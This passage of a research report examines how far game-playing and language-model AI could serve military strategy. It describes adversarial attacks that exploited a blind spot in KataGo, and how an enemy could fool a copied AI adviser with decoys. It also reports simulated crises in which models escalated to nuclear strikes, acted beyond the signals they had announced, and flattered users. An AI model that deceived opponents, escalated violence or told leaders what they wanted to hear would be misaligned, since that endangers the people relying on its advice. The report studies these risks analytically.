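- KataGo's updated versions never lost to the original attacker. After further training, which used 8 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence, a modified attacker won 92 per cent of its games.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a version that beat almost all the attackers it had met. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of its games against it.
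- A Go program with a different type of neural network had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw. A program that only plays opponents with its own weaknesses is unlikely to discover them. The repairs helped somewhat, since the attackers usually won less often when the defended programs searched longer. None removed the flaw, although a human can explain it to a beginner.

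The attack matters for war because the weakness it exploited did not show in KataGo's record. A program's rating measures its average results against its usual opponents, while an enemy looks for the situation in which the program does worst. Suppose the enemy of the commander with two armoured divisions in reserve has a copy of the commander's AI adviser and tests it with thousands of false pictures of the front. If the enemy finds that a few dozen decoy fuel trucks and a day of radio silence reliably make the AI predict an attack in the south, the enemy can do both and then attack in the north.

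An enemy without a copy would find this much harder. The Go attackers needed very many games against KataGo. Niemeijer, who knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and had three weeks to study it, won one game in twenty. An enemy's chances therefore depend heavily on whether it can practise against the system or a similar one. The original attack also worked against Go programs it had never trained on, which suggests that practising on a similar model may be enough. Armed forces that build planning tools on commercial language models should expect their rivals to rent or copy closely related models.

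This result also weakens a safeguard proposed in *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), an article by a U.S. Army War College professor and an Army officer. *Alien Oracles* suggests that commanders could trust a plan they do not understand if several independently developed AIs agree on it. Requiring agreement would catch errors peculiar to one system. But the ring of stones fooled several Go programs from different developers, and programs with a shared blind spot would agree on the same bad plan.

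Enemies in war can also take options away, and commanders routinely do so by blowing up bridges or jamming satellite links. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play programs on small games, mostly simplified poker, while an opponent blocked some of their moves. Cleverly chosen blocks did up to 4.8 times as much damage as random ones, and further training did not restore the programs' earlier strength. These games are much smaller than Go, so the finding may not hold for stronger programs.

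### The case for transfer

Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to far surpass human judgement in some complex military problems, because it can find patterns across millions of past games or sensor readings that no person could hold in mind, and can use self-play to explore strategies without being tied to human precedent. They compare Move 37 with Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, which succeeded although his fellow general William Sherman had thought it reckless. They think that to keep its advantage, the U.S. military needs AI to shape operational and strategic decisions.

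Their AlphaStar example fits the argument poorly. They cite it for strategies that a professional player called "unimaginably unusual", but AlphaStar depended heavily on human games. Later results support them better. In 2019 DeepMind thought a program had almost no chance of finding good StarCraft strategies without prior knowledge, but by 2026 a program had mastered Generals.io, a much simpler game, without any. Hidden information held back the strongest Stratego programs until 2025. The training run for Ataraxos, a Stratego program, cost a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepNash.

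Sokota and colleagues conclude that the method now suits many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Some military problems fit that description, such as moving convoys through ports or allocating interceptor missiles against a known type of raid, because engineers can model them and test the models against measurements. AI will probably reach superhuman planning on these problems first. They matter a good deal in a campaign, but a commander usually has to decide the campaign's purpose before solving them.

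General-purpose language models offer a different route, because they learn from text and from practice on many kinds of task, without a simulator of war. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In spring 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Some AI systems have also finished near the top of public tournaments for forecasting world events.

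This progress makes a superhuman strategist more plausible than the game results alone would, because a general model can read a treaty, a weather report and an enemy general's memoirs. However, METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The tasks are mostly software work that a computer or an expert can check, with no enemy trying to make the model fail. Finishing such a task half the time shows persistence and technical skill, but it is very little evidence that a model can judge an opponent.

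### The case against transfer

An AI that trains in a simulator learns strategies based on the simulator designers' assumptions about war. Suppose they assume that an enemy brigade stops fighting after losing 30 per cent of its soldiers. The AI will learn to inflict 30 per cent losses on each brigade and move on. If real brigades fight until they have lost half their soldiers, the AI's columns will leave enemy units behind them that are still fighting. More training does not help, because every game uses the same false assumption.

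Searching for the best plan makes such errors worse. For example, if every plan a system drafts has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the simulator misjudges each plan at random, typically by ten percentage points, the best-scoring of ten plans will appear to have about a 65 per cent chance. If the system drafts 300 plans, as software in one U.S. Air Force trial did for each problem, the best-scoring plan will appear to have about a 79 per cent chance, though its true chance is still 50. In practice some plans are better than others, so the search also finds real improvements, but the winning plan's score overstates them. A game program does not have this problem when its simulator is exact.

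Hill and Blair use Grant's Vicksburg campaign to argue that skill at strategy games transfers to war, but the campaign also shows how a simulator's assumptions can keep an AI from finding a good plan. Military doctrine in 1863 held that an army needed secure supply lines. If a designer had built that doctrine into a simulator, so that an army without a depot soon collapsed, an AI trained in it would never have proposed marching on Vicksburg as Grant did, or expected an enemy to do so.

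Opponents also change the rules during a war. They introduce new weapons, bring in allies, attack a financial system or decide that they can outlast heavy losses. In Go the attackers could only place stones or pass, and they still found moves that KataGo misjudged. An enemy in war has far more options. Human staffs also struggle with surprises and carry false assumptions into campaigns, so a commander needs to know whether the AI copes with surprise better than the staff does. Results from games with fixed rules cannot show this.

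### Tests that would be informative

The most useful tests would include the features of war that games leave out. One such test is a blind wargame between AI systems and expert teams. The organisers would write the scenarios after the AI's training had ended, so that it could not have seen them, and would give the human teams their normal data and enough time. The opposing players and the umpires would not know which side an AI was directing. Umpires would allow moves that nobody had listed in advance, such as bribing a port's manager or declaring a truce, and judge the effects themselves. Because the umpires' assumptions would affect their judgements, several independent panels should umpire the same scenario.

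Forecasts of live campaigns can be scored without umpires. An investigator could collect sealed forecasts about a war in progress from an AI, a human staff and a simple rule, such as "the front will not move this week". The forecasts could cover whether a town will fall within 30 days, or how many missiles one side will fire. The investigator can score each forecast by squaring its error, so an 80 per cent forecast that the town will fall scores 0.04 if it falls and 0.64 if it does not. The forecaster with the lowest average score is the most accurate. One war can supply hundreds of such questions, but many of them depend on the same events, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

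Forecasting also tests only whether the AI understands the war as the generals are fighting it, but a commander needs to know what would happen under a plan nobody has tried. A good forecasting record would still be valuable evidence, and a bad one would be a strong reason not to let the AI plan.

Exercises with adaptive opponents would test for flaws like KataGo's. The organisers could give a skilled opposing team a copy of the AI, several months and a large computing budget, and offer prizes for beating it, as Sokota and colleagues paid Niemeijer for each win and draw. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring how much computing power an attacker needs to defeat the system reliably. They also ask whether opponents can make an AI commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. The team should be able to remove some of the AI's options halfway through, by cutting its satellite link or closing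 its main port. If the AI still did better than expert staffs, that would be much stronger evidence of skill in military strategy than any ranking in a game. How many such trials a leader should demand depends on how much harm a wrong plan could do.

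## How do AI models behave when they play leaders in a crisis?

When language models play national leaders in simulated crises, they usually escalate, and in some experiments they use nuclear weapons. How often they do so depends heavily on the rules of the game and the instructions in the prompt. Few of these experiments had people play the same game, so it is unclear how much the models differ from human leaders. That difference matters for delegation because a wrong plan in a nuclear crisis could do more harm than almost any other.

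### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues set up a world of eight invented nations, each with its own history and goals. In each simulation, one language model played all eight. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training on human feedback that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

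Each game lasted 14 turns, each representing one day. On every turn, each nation could send messages to the others and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model then summarised the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyber-attack, and others with no conflict.

The researchers sorted the actions by severity and turned them into an escalation score. All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began peacefully. The models tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one without human-feedback training. Rivera and colleagues warned that the details of their prompts had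 probably affected the results.

Another early experiment, unlike this one, compared the models with humans. Researchers ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with teams drawn from 107 national security experts, then had language models simulate the teams. The game offered no nuclear options. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their choices with the framing of the scenario, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

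### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a much fuller experiment in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

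On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and then made two choices. One was a public signal of what it intended to do, and the other was its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The menu had 30 options, arranged as an "escalation ladder", an idea Payne took from the American strategist Herman Kahn. The models read a description of each option, while the program scored it with a number they could not see:

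- Complete surrender was −95, and a return to pre-crisis positions was 0.
- All-out conventional war was 100.
- A tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a military target, was 450.
- Threats to destroy cities were 850 and 950.
- Strategic nuclear war, an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, was 1,000.

The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. At nuclear levels, the program also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising a side's choice by one to three rungs. Only that side knew the increase was an accident.

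Four of the scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the models' results differed sharply between games with and without a deadline. The win rates exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher | Actions that matched the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 86% | 72% |
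| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 79% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint in games without a deadline, even as it lost, but reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder in every game with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would avoid nuclear weapons on the 19th. GPT-5.2 then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it called "controlled" in its written reasoning, and the accident rule turned them into strategic nuclear war. Claude built trust differently: at low levels of the ladder, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, however, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced.

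The win rates rest on very few games. If deadlines made no difference, a change in win rate as large as Claude's or GPT-5.2's would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the story. The first-strike prompt, for instance, includes the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". However, GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the race for minerals, where the scenario text does not mention them but describes the winner taking everything on turn 15.

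No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's lower choices to that level. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts had raised the possibility.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Payne (2026) reports in *Shall we play a game?*, an essay about the study, that 25 per cent of opponents de-escalated after a tactical nuclear strike. In the full paper, that figure covers every action at a nuclear level, including mere signals. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

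### Threats or strikes?

Accounts of the study differ on what happened in 95 per cent of the games. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats, while Live Science's headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, refers to strikes.

In Payne's paper, both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In 20 of the 21, at least one side also reached 450 or higher on the escalation scale, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns. The paper also describes use as less common than signalling, which is true of individual players, because a game counts as nuclear use even if only one side used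 the weapons.

The 95 per cent figure for nuclear use is slightly too high, though, because it counts everything at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, which do not involve firing anything. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, the number of games with a real strike falls to 17, or 81 per cent. Either way, most games included nuclear strikes, some of them possibly accidental.

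### Tests on later models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the software vendor Scale AI. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use.

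The researchers varied which real state was the decision-maker, added sentences that raised the pressure, and shuffled the order of the options. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Each question was separate, so no opponent responded to the answers and there was no game to win.

All eight models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and Claude never did. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Mentioning a threat to the nation's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the combined rate by 8 percentage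 points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, a Chinese model, but had no significant effect on the other five.

GPT-5.2 appears in both experiments, and in Payne's deadline games it reached the level of nuclear use every time. The two results are closer than they look, because Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games and Jensen and colleagues' 2 per cent is a share of answers. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include at least one. For 95 per cent of games to include one, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. Decisions in a game depend on one another, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the models were several times more likely to use nuclear weapons at each decision in Payne's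 games than when answering single questions.

### Where the escalation comes from

One explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to back down. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires the enemy to believe them. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, which are unlikely to appear in the training data. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but do not test it.

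In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the design of the game leads AI players to escalate. They had AI players act for Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players wrote their own moves and at first set their own goals. In the first version, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

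League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but they changed the instruction between two versions of the same game, which is fairly direct evidence that a goal can turn restraint into nuclear use. It is weaker evidence about why Payne's results were so much more violent, because his game also gave the players a menu. The instruction could also work together with the training texts, since a model that has read a great deal about coercion may draw on that reading only when it has something to win.

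A game at George Mason University shows that instructions can also make a model cautious. In November 2025, the university's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model's instructions were to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of its institutions, and to count a penalty for escalation that averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

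Over five turns the model kept up the pressure without open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged film of the incident. It never made a direct nuclear threat. Four specialists on Russia and the attachés reviewed the game and found the model more measured than the real Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty and partly to training texts, which she thinks lead models towards rational, consensus answers. Panda and Reddie also cite training texts, but to explain why models escalate. The explanation can account for almost any result until someone tests it, for instance by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

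There is also evidence that training texts are not the only cause of escalation. Rivera and colleagues cite research from before the current use of language models in wargames, which found that heavily automated games were more likely to end in nuclear use than games with less automation. That research suggested that the programs failed to account for costs that are hard to put into numbers, such as the horror of nuclear war.

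The scoring in Payne's game probably contributed to the models' behavior. A player gained territory by choosing a higher option than its opponent, so conceding while the other side was still fighting would usually have lost ground. The program also counted the threats at 850 and 950 as ordinary nuclear threats, worth only 350, until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A player couldn't get full value from a threat against cities before then. The models could not see the numbers, but they saw how territory changed after each turn. Their refusal to concede, which Payne found alarming, may have been sensible play under these rules.

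The choice of options offered to the models seems to matter less. Payne's list included eight ways to give ground, so the models did not escalate for lack of alternatives. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives. Most were close to an option already on the list, while eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force.

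A fictional setting may also make models less restrained. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium" by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. This does not show that the models would launch more often in fiction. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study also found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Someone who reads only the English answers would miss this difference.

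Models behave differently even in the same game. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going past a nuclear warning. On Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their patterns of answers. Rivera also found differences between models, and the most escalatory was the one without human-feedback training. Payne suspects that this kind of training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome, but he cannot check this because he has no access to OpenAI's training data.

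The best direct evidence is thin and concerns the goal and the score. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), two non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame design, which supports the view that simple changes can make a large difference. League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the causes. It would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether the players choose from a menu or write their own moves and whether they receive a goal or set one. They estimate that it would take a few hundred runs.

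### Would people have done better?

Games also encourage human players to act. League and Dawson call this a strong bias that runs contrary to reality, and argue that researchers should judge AI players against human ones, not against perfection. Payne judged his models partly against history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But leaders since then have been responsible for real cities, while Payne's models were playing for territory on a scale that ended at five. Researchers would have to give people the same scenarios, menu and scoring to learn whether the models are unusually aggressive.

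Payne did not compare the models with human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers because experts disagree so much that a useful sample would have to be large. The comparison with 107 experts remains the most relevant evidence on how models differ from people. Like the earlier research on automated wargames, it found the models more aggressive, but it tested old models and left out nuclear weapons. Payne also suggests that the historical record may make people look more restrained than they are. Luck might partly explain eighty years without nuclear use, in which case the nuclear taboo could be weaker than it appears.

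Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to use such games to predict what the Kremlin or the White House would do, but a much weaker objection when a government wants to know how an AI adviser might behave.

### From player to adviser

A model that fires missiles in a game would not necessarily start a war as an adviser, because a person can reject its recommendation. But the experiments show that a model's advice can change for reasons that should not affect it. In 24 per cent of cases on the escalation questions, the same model given the same prompt five times chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. An aide who asks only once would not see this variation.

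A staff can guard against some of this by asking the same question many times, with and without a deadline, and with the options in a different order. League and Dawson point out that repetition will not reveal a bias that affects every answer in the same way. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the models were reproducing the historical record. To catch that kind of error, the staff would need to compare the model's answers with an outside source, such as human experts or other models.

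The models recommended nuclear threats much more readily than nuclear use, so advice to threaten is a more immediate concern than advice to strike. Payne's games suggest that the threats might not work. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Those opponents were also language models, so human leaders might react differently.

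These experiments don't predict how a superhuman strategist would behave. The models made mistakes that a competent staff would catch. The model playing Russia offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and Gemini twice mistook GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings for bluffs just before losing to it. A better strategist would make fewer such errors but would not necessarily be more restrained. GPT-5.2 won Payne's deadline games by escalating, so a stronger player of the same game might use nuclear weapons sooner.

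A trend across generations of models would be more informative, but these experiments cannot show one because each used a different game. Payne recommends tracking the same patterns across successive versions. If stronger models escalated less under the same rules, and those rules rewarded players for keeping the peace, that would be some reason to expect restraint from a superhuman model.

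## What would an AI adviser change in a leader's decision for war?

An AI adviser would probably change what a leader knows, fears and considers well before it changed who gives the order. It could suggest options nobody in the room had thought of and contradict a leader when ministers would not. It could also lead them all to the same mistake. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have tested cadets, ordinary adults and experts playing officials, but never a cabinet deciding on a real war.

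### Where an AI could enter the decision

A head of government usually decides on war in several stages, and an AI could be involved in each. The order and importance of the stages differ between countries.

| Stage | What people do now | What an AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Agencies judge what the enemy can do and intends to do | Summarise reports, flag warning signs, forecast an attack |
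| Military options | Staffs draft courses of action and estimate their costs | Add options, estimate losses and the chance of success |
| Legal advice | Government lawyers judge whether the law allows force | Search precedents, summarise the lawyers' opinion |
| Cabinet or security council | Ministers argue and the leader chooses | Answer questions in the room, criticise the favoured plan |
| Legislature | Members question ministers and may vote | Brief members, help draft the government's case |

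Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows how much can depend on a summary. On 7 March the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, gave the prime minister, Tony Blair, a long opinion on whether the war would be lawful, with arguments on both sides. Ten days later the cabinet received only a short statement that it would be, and the House of Commons voted for war the next day. An AI that condensed legal opinions for ministers could also drop such doubts, even if no one chose to leave them out.

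Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe two ways existing AI could influence the decision to go to war. The first is automated self-defence, in which a state lets a machine respond on its own to an apparent attack, for instance in cyberspace or with underwater drones. This delegates the decision to the machine, and the leader might learn of it only afterwards. The second is decision support. They think AI will inevitably be used directly in decisions on war, and soon, but concede that this is still speculation. AI already contributes indirectly, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information.

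The legal scholar Ashley Deeks examines the first route through three scenarios in which an autonomous system starts a war by mistake. Erskine and Miller summarise them as involving a flawed system, a poisoned system and competing AI systems. In one, an undersea vehicle escalates partly because it cannot interpret a warning shot, which a human captain would understand as a signal to stop but software may register only as someone firing.

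### More options and franker advice

The best evidence that an AI could widen a leader's choices comes from a December 2023 wargame at George Mason University, described in *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024). Two versions of the U.S. deputies committee, the senior officials who prepare decisions for the president's cabinet-level advisers, handled the same crisis. People played one committee and GPT-4 played every member of the other. In the scenario, a U.S. destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces stopped other ships from helping it. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

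GPT-4 produced long lists of measures on every turn, while the human committee concentrated on a few large decisions. Its lists included plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda, none of which the committee had considered. The members didn't have these lists during the game, but they said afterwards that they would probably have considered such suggestions and often adopted them. They also said they would have welcomed the same ideas from a staff, which a real committee has.

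In the game, GPT-4 tried to limit the confrontation, and China attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. The human committee threatened force more readily, and China backed down. Jaffer and Jones think the difference in signals influenced the China team. However, Americans played that team and were not fully separated from the human committee, and each committee played only once. GPT-4 also ignored some questions and kept its initial priorities as the crisis changed. The game is too small to show that people are better at deterrence, but it is a reason not to assume that a cautious adviser is safe.

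An AI could also give warnings that a human adviser with a career to protect would not. Leaders who punish bad news tend to hear it late. But frankness would not have been enough when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) points out that both Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. An AI that had learned from those experts might have repeated their forecast with great confidence.

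Language models can also tell leaders what they want to hear. Training on human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, because the update made the model too flattering. A president who asks "How can we win within a month?" is more likely to be given a plan, and less likely to be told no, than one who asks "Can we win within a month?" Leaders can also reword a question, or change vendors, until they get the answer they want. An aide could reduce the problem by asking for the strongest case for and against the war in separate sessions, and giving the leader both.

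### One adviser in a small room

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, on how an AI would affect a group of senior decision-makers. Technology and regional experts were given an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, then a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people at the table. The decision took longer because they had the AI's advice to assess as well.

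The delay could hurt if the enemy used it to seize the initiative, or help if it made officials question their assumptions. Chivvis and Kavanagh also thought the effect could reverse if the group believed that the AI knew everything, because an analyst might then hesitate to contradict it and everyone could converge on its view. One expert compared this to having Henry Kissinger in the meeting. The workshop was a discussion without measurements, and the assistant had no track record for the experts to judge. Leaders would probably ask an adviser fewer questions if they had seen it prove right fifty times.

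Agreement among advisers means less if they have all consulted the same AI. Suppose three advisers would each miss an enemy's trap 20 per cent of the time. If they work independently, all three will miss it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If they all take their assessment from one AI that misses it 20 per cent of the time, the leader will hear three people agree on a mistake in 20 per cent of cases. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect them to adopt different systems and produce competing advice. Competing advice would confuse a president who had to decide quickly, but it would show that the question was unsettled.

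### How readily do people follow the machine?

Survey experiments measure automation bias more exactly, though on a much simpler decision. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

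People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after its advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The pattern implies that a short briefing on AI could make a minister more deferential, while longer training might correct this. The survey did not test the effect of training, however, because it only compared people who already had different levels of knowledge.

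In a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages count every round with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and allowed for differences such as practice scores, they estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

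Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would suggest that distrust is the larger problem. That figure is probably too high. The calculation includes 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's first answer. Cadets who sensibly kept that answer would be counted as rejecting the advice.

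Distrust of a machine can still be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

The cadets' response to labels matters more for a superhuman adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Chance decided whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, though Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. The cadets trusted a description, as a cabinet might trust a vendor's claims. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors by deferring to automation when it is consistently accurate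 than when its accuracy varies. That fits the concern from the Army War College wargame that officers would check a better model less.

These results do not transfer directly to a leader's decision for war. The participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a plane, and the clues were on the screen. Horowitz and Kahn chose the task because relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, do it. A president has more time and more advisers, but cannot look up the right answer. Other studies have asked U.S. officers how far they would trust AI in strategic decisions, but their answers are a poor guide to whether they would catch a bad recommendation in a crisis.

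### Reading an adversary

Leaders often mistake an enemy's fear for aggression, because a state that moves its missiles because it expects an attack looks much like one preparing to launch. In a policy brief for the Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders read an adversary in a crisis, as a complement to their own judgement. An AI might, for example, compare a mobilisation with twenty years of the same army's exercises and point out that it looked routine. It could also remind leaders how their own deployments look to the adversary.

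Raven Sentry, an AI tool that a U.S. special forces unit developed with contractors, reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with 70 per cent accuracy. It had many attacks to learn from, whereas surprise attacks by major powers are rare. Suppose the chance of such an attack in any month is 1 per cent, and an AI would predict 90 per cent of attacks but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the months without one. Only about one in twelve of its warnings would be real. A leader who knew only that the system predicted 90 per cent of attacks might go to war over a false alarm.

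An enemy is even harder to read when it also uses AI. In the Carnegie workshop, the experts received intelligence that China had removed people from part of its decision-making, and they struggled to tell whether its moves came from an AI or a person. A leader could then mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when an AI-enabled weapon had caused it than when only a human operator was involved. A rival may also try to mislead a leader's AI. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that states whose plans have become predictable might accept short-term losses to do this.

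### A percentage for victory

Just war theory, the tradition of moral argument about when states may fight, includes a rule that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. People have judged this prospect so badly that an AI able to estimate it seems useful, but Renic thinks AI is more likely to distort the judgement than to improve it. He concedes that leaders throughout history have overestimated their chances and underestimated the costs, and that some have fought out of revenge or fear.

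His main reason is that success has no common measure. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. In Libya in 2011, any competent system would have predicted that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but the state then fell apart. Renic also notes that luck and the will to fight are hard to measure, and that American leaders fatally underestimated their enemies' will in Vietnam.

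A figure can also seem more exact than the evidence allows. An AI might give a 70 per cent chance of victory because the attacker won seven of the ten most similar wars. That record is statistically compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, but a minister who sees only "70 per cent" would not know this.

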